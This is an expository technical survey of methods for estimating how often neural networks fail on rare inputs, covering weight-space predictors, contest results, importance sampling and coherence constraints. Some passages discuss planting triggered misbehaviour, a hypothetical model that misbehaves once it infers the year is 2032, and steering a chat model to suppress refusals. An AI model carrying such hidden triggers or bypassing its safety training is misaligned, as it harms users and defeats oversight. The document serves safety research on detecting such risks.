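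*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) introduces predictors that keep the connections and still respect the symmetry. For one hidden layer, a simple way to do this is to apply the same small function g to each neuron's weights and bias and add up the results, g(w₁, b₁, v₁) + … + g(wₙ, bₙ, vₙ), so that the total doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

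Deeper networks are harder to handle because reordering the neurons in one layer rearranges the weight matrices on both sides of it. The predictor's layers must then be equivariant, meaning that reordering the input network's neurons reorders the predictor's internal values in the same way. A final step sums over neurons, so the prediction does not depend on their order. Navon and colleagues characterised every affine layer with these properties and showed that three operations are enough to build them: pooling values over neurons, copying pooled values back to the neurons, and applying fully connected layers.

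Extending this to other architectures took further work. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) developed similar layers but left ResNets, transformers and very large networks to future work. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) generalised the approach beyond simple feedforward networks. Other researchers represented a network as a graph and trained graph-processing models on it. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) still describes permutation-respecting designs as the state of the art for MLP weights.

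These designs don't remove every redundancy. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. The same 2026 paper distinguishes maps that depend only on the function from maps that handle reordered neurons consistently but may still depend on how the weights express the function. Expected loss and the probability of an output belong to the first group. A predictor from the second group can give different estimates for two networks that behave identically.

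An estimator can also read only part of the network. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) takes the weight matrix X of the most informative layer and multiplies it by a matrix U of learned probe vectors. An encoder then predicts the network's attributes from the product XU, which makes the input much smaller. The attributes in this line of work include the class of data a model was trained on. One layer may well reveal that, but a failure probability depends on how all the layers act together.

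Other methods send learned probe inputs through the whole network. They resemble sampling, but with a few carefully chosen inputs and a learned rule for interpreting the responses. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when such responses, including hidden activations, are enough to identify the function that a network computes. Identifying the function would not by itself solve the estimation problem, because anyone who has the weights already has the function and averaging it over the inputs still takes a lot of computation.

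### Learned and explicit estimators in the same contest

ARC and AIcrowd's estimation contest allows a direct comparison between trained predictors and explicit algorithms, since both had to estimate the same average activations. The scoring rules favoured trained predictors, because AIcrowd counted only the computation an estimator did after it received a network and excluded labelling and training.

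Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, reports the most extensive attempt at a learned estimator, on the Phase 1 networks, which had about 2.1 million weights each. Pepper first tried a predictor that maps weights directly to average activations. The best version had 49 million parameters and was trained on 15,000 networks.

Pepper's other design kept the layer-by-layer structure of covariance propagation but added small learned components, with about 392,000 parameters in total, to correct the values it propagates. These values are the means, the second moments and a compressed substitute for the third cumulants. Pepper trained the components by backpropagation through all 32 layers on 499,000 random networks.

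| Estimator | Networks in training corpus | Mean squared error, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction from weights | 15,000 | 928 |
| Covariance propagation, nothing learned | none | 59 |
| Propagation with learned corrections | 499,000 | 15 |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo, same arithmetic as the row above | none | 3.8 |

The direct predictor's error was about 16 times that of plain covariance propagation. More data reduced the error, but Pepper's extrapolation to a million networks still gives an error of about 200 millionths, more than three times that of plain covariance propagation. Learned corrections cut the error of covariance propagation to about a quarter, but sampling with the same amount of arithmetic was about four times more accurate than the corrected version.

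After submitting the corrected estimator, Pepper also found that its most elaborate learned component, an attention mechanism, used 61% of the billed compute but contributed almost nothing. Without it, the estimator would have lost to quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of only 1.35 at equal arithmetic, or 2.5 if the sampler skips neurons that never fire.

To test what the corrections had learned, Pepper also replaced the estimator's second moments with the true ones at every layer, and the error rose from about 18 to 25 millionths. One of the corrections had introduced a large, wrong component that compensated for mistakes elsewhere. Training for accuracy at the last layer had made the intermediate numbers less useful as checkable claims about the network, even though the estimator still contained the explicit formulas.

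Two smaller efforts produced no worthwhile improvement. In *The Compendium*, trim_qewas (2026) trained a network on just 48 examples to predict the error of a fast analytic estimate. On 12 other networks, the correction slightly increased the error, from 0.564 to 0.588, and the predictions had almost no correlation with the actual errors. trim_qewas concludes that no easily computed description of a random network contains the answer, but 48 examples are too few to support that. SkyeNygaard tried several learned correction models and found that none was worth the compute it required.

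*A technique census of Phase 1* finds that, in the published attempts, corrections worked when entrants fitted them to the states that the corrected estimator itself produced as it moved through the layers. One such method reduced its baseline's error by a factor of about 8.4. Corrections that entrants fitted separately and then attached mostly failed on new networks. The layers' errors partly cancel, so a correction that looks right in isolation can disrupt that cancellation and make the final answer worse.

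On the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2, the explicit approach was far ahead. In September 2026, 504aldo, then ranked about tenth, reported in *Everything we tried* a version of cumulant propagation that scored about 200 times better than sampling. Adding a regression to correct its output improved it by only 1%. Adding just one fitted number per layer, 16 in all, roughly halved the error. These numbers, which 504aldo fitted on eight networks, stood in for fourth-cumulant information that took too much computation to carry.

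The shape of the networks explains much of the difference between the phases. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry measured where analytic formulas stop beating sampling and found the two almost exactly level at the Phase 1 shape. Learned predictors are also at a disadvantage on random weights, which contain no regularities from training for them to discover. The contest is strong evidence against replacing a good formula with a trained network on random MLPs. It does not show how the two would compare on trained networks, where the formulas lose their guarantees.

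### The amortization gap

A single predictor that serves every network will usually be less accurate than a separate estimator fitted to each network. The average loss in accuracy is called the amortization gap. The term comes from variational inference, a method of approximating probability distributions, in which an encoder network can output an approximation for each data point in one pass. Optimising the approximation separately for each point is slower but usually more accurate.

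In variational inference, the user can measure this gap by optimising the encoder's output further for a single data point and seeing how much the objective improves. This works because computing the objective does not require the right answer. A predictor of network quantities normally has no such objective, so the user needs the true value, or a good sampling estimate of it, to measure how far the prediction could improve on a particular network.

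Contest entrants had reference values, so they could measure similar gaps. One entrant, trim_qewas, tested an explicit estimator with adjustable settings. Using the true answer to choose one scale factor per network improved the score by a factor of 1.25, but inferring the scale factor improved it by a factor of only 1.003. Adjusting a larger set of coefficients could have improved accuracy by a factor of 1.72, but a predictor trained on 1,000 networks with 55 features achieved only 1.002. Each network had a better setting, but the predictor could not identify it from these features.

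The amortization gap can also make a predictor miscalibrated on exactly the networks that matter. A predictor trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average label of the networks it can't distinguish. Suppose it can't distinguish between 1,000 networks, of which 990 fail once in a million uses and 10 fail once in a thousand. Its best prediction for all of them is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct on average but about 11 times too high for the safe networks and 91 times too low for the dangerous ones.

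A predictor's error bars can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for every dangerous network. Suppose ten of 1,000 held-out networks are dangerous. A predictor whose 90% intervals contain the true value for 900 of the networks counts as calibrated, even if the 100 misses include all ten dangerous ones. Calibration on held-out networks also carries over to a new network only if that network comes from a similar source. The predictors that Unterthiner and colleagues and Pepper trained return a single number, so they don't indicate when a network is unlike those in their training data.

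### What the labels cost

Labelling 10,000 networks with a million runs each takes 10¹⁰ runs. If each later use of the predictor saves a million runs, it takes 10,000 uses to save as many runs as the labelling took. In general, with N networks, m runs per label and s runs saved per use, the break-even point is Nm/s uses. Training the predictor raises the break-even point, and so does training the networks if they do not already exist.

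The saving s depends on how accurate the predictor is, however precise its labels were. Pepper's corrected estimator was about as accurate as 1,300 runs of sampling. If a predictor with that accuracy took no computation to use, it would save 1,300 runs each time, and it would need about 7.7 million uses to make up for 10¹⁰ runs of labelling. Pepper's estimator actually took as much arithmetic as 6,130 runs, more than the 1,300 it would replace, so it could never make up for the labelling.

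A label can take far fewer than a million runs, though. Sampling error is as likely to make a label too high as too low, so the errors tend to cancel when a predictor learns from many networks. Labelling 10,000 networks with 1,000 runs each takes only 10⁷ runs, and the predictor may be more precise than any of its labels. This doesn't work for rare events, because nearly all the labels would be zero.

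Pepper, writing as keenanpepper, chose to use precise training labels. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* reports that the labels have about 16 times the noise of the contest's reference values. Those references rest on about a billion runs per network, which suggests about 60 million runs per training label and 3 × 10¹³ runs for the whole corpus. The networks were random, so they needed no training, and Pepper did not have to store them because each can be regenerated from a seed.

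### A new frontier network has no peers

None of this applies to a developer's newest frontier model, because there are not 10,000 comparable models, or even 100. Training 100 peers with only 1% of its compute each would take as much compute as training the model itself, and they would all be far weaker. Labelling them would also require running each one many times.

The predictor would therefore have to learn from smaller or older networks. A model with a trillion parameters has about 200 million times as many as the classifiers that Unterthiner and colleagues studied, and 60,000 times as many as the Phase 2 networks. A frontier model may also have abilities, and ways of failing, that none of the smaller networks had. The transfer from tiny classifiers to ResNets is encouraging, but the difference in size was much smaller, and the task was to rank networks by ordinary accuracy. *WeightCLIP*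 (2026) notes that researchers have begun to study how the makeup of a collection affects generalisation.

A developer could create a population of models closer to the frontier model by fine-tuning it in thousands of slightly different ways. *The Reference Matters* considers such families, called model trees, whose members descend from a common ancestor. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training, and every member has the same size and architecture as the frontier model. A predictor trained on the family might learn how particular changes to the weights affect behaviour.

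But the members also share whatever the ancestor learned. If every descendant inherits a hidden flaw unchanged, they will all have the same label for it, and the predictor can't learn what the flaw looks like in the weights. The family would also be full of the near-duplicates that Unterthiner and colleagues took care to avoid, so the predictor could score very well on held-out members and still fail on the next model the developer trains from scratch.

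## Where would labels for rare events come from?

A learned estimator of failure probabilities needs the true failure probability of every network it trains on. If a network fails once in a billion uses, it takes about 10⁹ runs to see a single failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the probability accurately. With N runs and a failure probability p, the relative error of the measured rate is about 1/√(Np), so measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% takes about 10¹¹ runs per network.

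Noisy labels can replace precise ones for common events, but for rare events they help only if there are enough failures across all the networks. Suppose there are 10,000 networks, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. A million runs of each would produce only about ten failures. About ten networks would have a label of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high, and the rest would have a label of zero. These labels can't be used to tell whether the ten networks are more dangerous or just had bad luck.

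### Losses that compare ratios

The usual training objective, squared error, would make little use of even perfect labels. If a network's true failure probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. If another network fails 10% of the time and the predictor estimates 10.1%, the squared error is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times larger. Training would therefore improve the estimates for frequent failures but not for rare ones.

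A loss that compares probabilities by their ratio avoids this. One option is the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the truth. Another is the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate q equals p. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. These figures are the same whether p is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹.

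The two losses lead to different estimates when a predictor can't tell networks apart. In the earlier example of 1,000 indistinguishable networks, 990 fail once in a million uses and 10 fail once in a thousand. The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, so the prediction that minimises it is the true average failure rate, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The logarithmic loss is instead minimised by averaging the logarithms of the rates, which gives about 1.07 × 10⁻⁶, so the ten dangerous networks barely affect the estimate.

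*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) defines a family of losses with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. It also adds a small constant so that an estimate of zero has a large but finite loss. These losses make training sensitive to small probabilities, but they all still compare the estimate with a label, and they don't make the labels any easier to obtain.

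### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark on trained networks small enough to compute the labels by brute force. They used three transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and code. The rare event was a particular token (a word or part of one) being the model's top prediction for the next token.

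Wu and Hilton used eight formally defined input distributions, each of which drew every token independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another English words, and another fragments of Python code ending in a colon. They developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

For ground truth, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually never produce the token.

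Two of their four methods use importance sampling. This draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability:

Pr[event] = average over x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[event happens on x].

Suppose that an event has probability 10⁻⁹ under the original distribution and 1/10 under q. The samples from q on which the event happens then have an average weight of 10⁻⁸, and multiplying this by 1/10 gives the original probability, 10⁻⁹. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every input on which the event happens, but a poor choice of q makes it extremely noisy.

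The simpler version, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token in each position raises the target token's score, then makes the helpful tokens more probable. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss an output that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

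The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. On random inputs, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, then fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the gap would close. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) explains that the bell curve fitted the bulk of the scores but not their tails.

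Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the model's last hidden activations on random inputs and splits each into a part along a direction that matters for the target token and a remainder. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated. QLD then treats them as independent, which is a further assumption, so that any first part can be combined with any remainder. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick counts how many would produce the target token without checking each one. The method is still partly inductive because it relies on sampled activations.

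The average Itakura–Saito losses over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every size, and both kinds of method beat plain sampling, although GLD barely did. Its estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Results varied a lot between distributions. On Spanish text, for example, QLD beat MHIS at all three sizes.

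The comparison somewhat favoured importance sampling, which needs a new set of runs for each target token, whereas QLD reuses one set for all 256. With many more runs, QLD improved but still levelled off at a worse score than the importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton attribute this to a poor independence assumption.

### A correction that needed labels

The scores in the table are not for the raw estimates. Many of the methods often returned exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each estimate x through the formula

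ax^c + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. An estimate of zero becomes b, so b acts as a floor. To score one token, they fitted the formula on the true probabilities of the others. GLD had a fitted formula of its own.

This is a small learned layer on top of a formal method. It has only three parameters and each fit held out a token, so overfitting is a minor concern. A more serious problem is that the fit used true probabilities, which took 4.3 billion runs of the same network on the same distribution. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have such labels in deployment, since the estimator is supposed to replace them.

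Parulekar and Liu rescored the methods without the correction, and the ranking changed. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Under a loss that treats over- and underestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's new method came first on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. Under a loss that penalises underestimates heavily, QLD beat the new method because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling therefore won in the original study partly because labels were available to correct its zeros.

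The labels are also imprecise for the rarest events. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its measured probability is about 48% of the true value.

### A rare-event test without labels

ARC's cumulant propagation has no fitted parameters, so it needs labels only to check its estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests it on rare events. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers. ARC replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. ARC tested 205 random seeds and grouped the results by true probability.

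The version of cumulant propagation that tracks third-order cumulants used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With N samples, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N, here about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, plain sampling's typical error would be ten times the probability. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at those probabilities, which plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match. Cumulant propagation outperformed every other method in the test until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N.

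This is much better than anything in the language model study, but the task was much easier. In a wide random network, the input to the threshold is nearly Gaussian, so a few statistics of its bulk largely determine its tail. In the trained transformers, the bulk predicted the tail poorly, as the failure of GLD showed.

### Substitutes for brute force

Rough labels might be good enough to train a learned estimator. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a system that sometimes causes catastrophes deliberately would do so far more often than a benign system would by accident. An estimator would then only have to tell these two rates apart. But each easier way to get labels relies on an assumption, and any label errors that assumption causes carry over to a predictor trained on them.

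The most direct option is brute force on networks that are small enough. Wu and Hilton's ground truth took about 10¹¹ runs, which labelled many tokens at once but covered only three networks. Labelling 10,000 such networks on one distribution would take about 4 × 10¹³ runs, similar to the total behind Pepper's training corpus. A network with only 20 binary inputs can be labelled exactly, because it has only about a million possible inputs. This approach relies on rare failures looking the same in the weights of large networks as in those of tiny ones.

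Researchers could also plant rare behaviours, for example by training a network to misbehave whenever three particular words appear in particular places. If each word appears in its place independently with probability 1/1000 under the input distribution, the trigger has probability 10⁻⁹, which serves as the label without any sampling. This assumes that the network responds reliably to the trigger and that its unplanned failures are rarer still. The approach also assumes that natural failures resemble planted ones, since a predictor trained on these labels might learn only to recognise the planting procedure.

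Correct labels for planted behaviours may not be enough to train a good estimator either, because the trigger may be hard to find from the weights. ARC describes a family of functions in which half output 0 on every input and half output 1 on exactly one of N possible inputs. Telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. Whoever generated the functions could label them all correctly, but a predictor that can't tell them apart could do no better than answer with the average label, 1/(2N), for every function.

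Importance sampling can produce labels for larger models, at least for moderately rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a chat model answers a given query harmfully when its answers vary at random. One model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once with its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once when it gave 10,000 random answers per query.

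The sampler draws answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector that suppresses refusals to the model's activations. It then reweights the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per query, too few to check the method at much lower probabilities.

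For the estimate to be right on average, the unsafe model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this formally, for example by mixing in some of the original model's own behaviour. In practice, the samples can still miss harmful answers that the unsafe model rarely gives. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and another with probability 10⁻⁴, and the unsafe model often gives the first kind but hardly ever the second. The estimate will usually be near 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times too low, and the samples will show no sign of a problem.

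Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Six steps with probability 0.1 each give a probability of 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 independent samples per step, or 6,000 in total, the product has a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million samples to reach the same error. The method requires a score that rises gradually towards the event, so that inputs that pass one step are a useful starting point for finding inputs that pass the next.

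In Parulekar and Liu's version, the score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. At each step, the algorithm discards the activations with low scores, copies the rest, and nudges the copies at random to spread them out again. It draws these activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, which avoids searching through text. The result is therefore a probability under that distribution, and some activations counted as hits may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

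Extrapolation estimates the rarest cases from less rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific output, a single run of the model gives this probability exactly, however small it is. The paper then examines how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of this probability by a constant factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000.

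Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and always assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

### Triggers that never appear in training

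Hilton gives the example of a model that infers the current year from every input and behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Nobody has real documents from 2032. If testers change the dates on old newspaper articles, other details will not match the new dates, and a capable model may detect this. If the input distribution contains no convincing document from 2032, the probability of failure under that distribution is zero, so a label of zero would be correct but would not indicate what the model will do in 2032.

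One response is to widen the distribution by filling in names and other details at random, since testers don't know who will be president in 2032. A tiny fraction of the documents will then happen to be convincing, which gives the failure a small positive probability that an estimator could in principle detect. However, all the substitutes for labels can still fail on this kind of trigger.

Importance sampling would have to find at least one convincing document. Gradients can guide the search if the model comes closer to failing as a document becomes more convincing. If the model reacts only when every detail fits, gradients don't help, and the estimate is zero. An extreme case is a model that misbehaves only if a cryptographic hash of its input begins with a long string of zeros. The hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so no efficient search for such inputs is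 known. Altering the model's activations to make it unsafe doesn't solve this. The altered model may give many harmful answers to ordinary queries, but the reweighted estimate still covers only those queries, not the ones that contain the trigger.

Splitting fails for a similar reason. If the score stays flat until every condition holds, the six steps of 0.1 become one step of 10⁻⁶, which is as hard to sample as the original event. Extrapolation would fit its curve to prompts that are risky for ordinary reasons. A trigger that affects one prompt in a hundred million would not change the ten highest risks among a thousand prompts, so the forecast would be the same with or without it. Planted behaviours cover only the kinds of trigger researchers have thought of. Networks small enough for brute force may be too simple to infer the current year.

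A hand-designed estimator has an advantage here because it doesn't need an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that string. For the 2032 model, Hilton hopes that an algorithm could find, say, three neurons that each respond to one detail of a document, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three fired. The algorithm could then estimate the probability that they all fire without producing a document that makes them do so.

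So far this is only a hope about trained language models. ARC also concedes that if testers can't include the trigger in the input distribution, even a good estimate of the probability under that distribution will miss the danger. A learned estimator might recognise the same three neurons, but if all its labels came from sampling, a network with the trigger would have the same label as one without it.

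## Can coherence constraints replace missing labels?

If two estimates contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a learned estimator gives a probability of 0.010 that a network will produce a harmful output on a random prompt. It also gives a probability of 0.004 that the prompt will have an odd number of words and the output will be harmful, and 0.002 that the prompt will have an even number of words and the output will be harmful. Every prompt has either an odd or an even number of words, so the last two probabilities should add up to 0.010, but they add up to 0.006.

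A coherence constraint is a rule, like this one, about how estimates must relate to one another. Checking it takes three runs of the estimator and none of the network, and is as easy for a probability of 10⁻⁹ as for one of 10⁻². Brute force rarely supplies labels for one-in-a-billion events, so training an estimator to be coherent might seem to be a way around the missing labels.

### The properties of a coherent estimator

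Write G(X) for an estimate of X given some fixed set of arguments. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | G(c) = c for any constant c |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y) |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps G(X) ≥ 0 whatever other arguments G receives |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves G(X) unchanged |
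| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments leaves G(X) unchanged |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY) = G(X)G(Y) if no argument relates X to Y |

The rule about odd and even prompts is a case of linearity. The properties are weaker than they may look, because a proof has no effect until someone supplies it. For example, G(2 × 2) doesn't have to be 4 until G is given an argument that includes the multiplication. The requirements on irrelevant arguments and on independence are also informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities.

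The properties also don't guarantee that each new argument improves the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so this valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could have corrected any error it could predict. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Given no arguments, the estimator assigns each digit 4.5, so it estimates the sum as 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5.

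The property they call iterated estimation applies this principle to later estimates. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Suppose G has the calculation for √101 but not the one for √102. Its present estimate, 90.5, should equal the expected value of its estimate once it has both. The digit for √102 turns out to be 4, which lowers the estimate to 90, but the earlier calculation gave no reason to predict a decrease.

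A related property, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are also subsets of Π. In plain terms, an estimate of some other quantity X, made from arguments that G already had, should not help to predict the error in the estimate of Y. If it did, adding a multiple of it would have improved the estimate of Y.

Both properties concern G's estimates of its own output, which leaves a loophole. A program could recognise questions of the form "what will G return?" and repeat its current estimate. It would then satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", even if its other estimates were no better.

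Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a third property, accuracy, which replaces the outer G with a true average over many expressions Y. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The errors of the estimator 3c₂ average zero but are correlated with c₁, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁. Checking accuracy requires true values, so an accuracy constraint would still need labels. The 2024 paper rejects accuracy for other reasons. In one test problem, the average product of correlated Gaussian variables, finding the regression weights that combine even two simple estimates accurately is computationally intractable. In another, the permanent of a matrix, the accurate combination of three estimates can be negative for a matrix with no negative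 entries. A natural combination that avoids this is not accurate.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, linearity and respect for proofs have "stood the test of time", but an estimator can have both and still behave unreasonably.

### A square with a negative estimate

A hand-written estimator can be incoherent. Covariance propagation, for example, is faster if it tracks only some covariances. In the sparse version that Christiano and colleagues describe, an argument is a list of pairs worth tracking, and the method treats every other covariance as zero.

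Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The method tracks Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 and Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z), so it works with this covariance matrix:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | 0 (untracked) |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0 (untracked) | 0.9 | 1 |

Now it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Expanding the square gives

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

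The average of a square can't be negative. The error comes from setting Cov(X, Z) to zero. If X and Z are each strongly correlated with Y, they must be correlated with each other, and here Cov(X, Z) has to lie between 0.62 and 1. The average of the square is −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z), so it is between 0.04 and 0.8.

Christiano and colleagues object to replacing negative estimates of squares with zero, because this throws away the information behind the estimate and, in a simple version, breaks linearity. Zero is also impossible in this example, because it would require Cov(X, Z) to be 0.6. A better repair is to set the missing covariance to its maximum-entropy value, which adds no structure beyond the tracked numbers. That value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it gives an estimate of 0.42.

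Tracking every covariance also solves the problem and takes a tolerable amount of computation. But the same problem arises with higher cumulants, where no known fix avoids an exponential slowdown. For example, if X has variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and the method sets the untracked sixth cumulant to zero, it estimates the average of (100X − X³)² as below −8,000, even though the average of a square can't be negative. Cumulant propagation has all of the 2022 properties except respect for proofs.

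Ordinary sampling avoids this problem if it uses the same batch of inputs for every quantity, because its estimates then add up correctly and those of squared quantities are never negative.

### From a rule to a training loss

To train a learned estimator to be coherent, a developer can penalise violations. For the harmful-output example, the penalty could be the squared gap,

(0.010 − 0.004 − 0.002)² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

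This penalty needs no label. If training could adjust the three outputs freely, gradient descent would lower the total and raise each part by the same amount until the parts summed to the total, at about 0.0087 for the total and 0.0053 and 0.0033 for the parts. But the penalty contains no information about which number was wrong. If the true total was 0.010, training has made the estimate of the total less accurate.

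Squared gaps, like squared errors, also become negligible for rare events. Penalising the squared logarithm of the ratio between the total and the sum of its parts avoids this. In the example, this penalty is (ln(0.010/0.006))², or 0.26, and it would be the same if all three estimates were a million times smaller, so it can't reveal when an estimator's probabilities are all a million times too small. The squared gap doesn't penalise an estimator that returns zero for everything, because the total then equals the sum of its parts.

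Instead of using a penalty, we could build the constraint into the architecture. The model could output a total t and a fraction s between 0 and 1, and report the two parts as st and (1 − s)t. The parts would then always add up to t, even on networks unlike any in training, where a penalty can't guarantee that they will.

This works for one way of dividing the inputs. But the same event can also be divided by the prompt's language, its first word or any other feature, and every division should give the same total. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, states the rule for a circuit C with input bits x₁, …, xₙ. For every bit xᵢ,

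G(C) = ½[G(C with xᵢ = 0) + G(C with xᵢ = 1)].

Applying this to all n bits in turn shows that G(C) must be the average of 2ⁿ estimates, one for each complete input. An architecture could guarantee this by storing an estimate for every input, but that would take as long as running the circuit on all of them.

Neyman gives a fast algorithm that obeys the rule without such a table. It models the circuit's output as a sum of a few simple terms, chosen to agree with every proof it has received. The sum's average over any set of inputs obtained by fixing some bits is easy to calculate. The algorithm satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs, but its answers are partly arbitrary, because many sets of estimates usually fit the proofs and it returns whichever one its solver finds.

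Choosing the centre of the possible set seems less arbitrary, but it lets irrelevant arguments change the estimates. If nothing is known about three circuits, the estimate for each is ½. Now suppose someone defines a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, and supplies the inequalities that hold for any such combination. These inequalities don't restrict the values the original three can take, yet the estimates for those three rise to 0.56.

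The algorithm's estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and always keep its estimates in that range, unless P = PP. If P = PP, a fast algorithm could count the solutions of any logical formula, which complexity theorists very much doubt.

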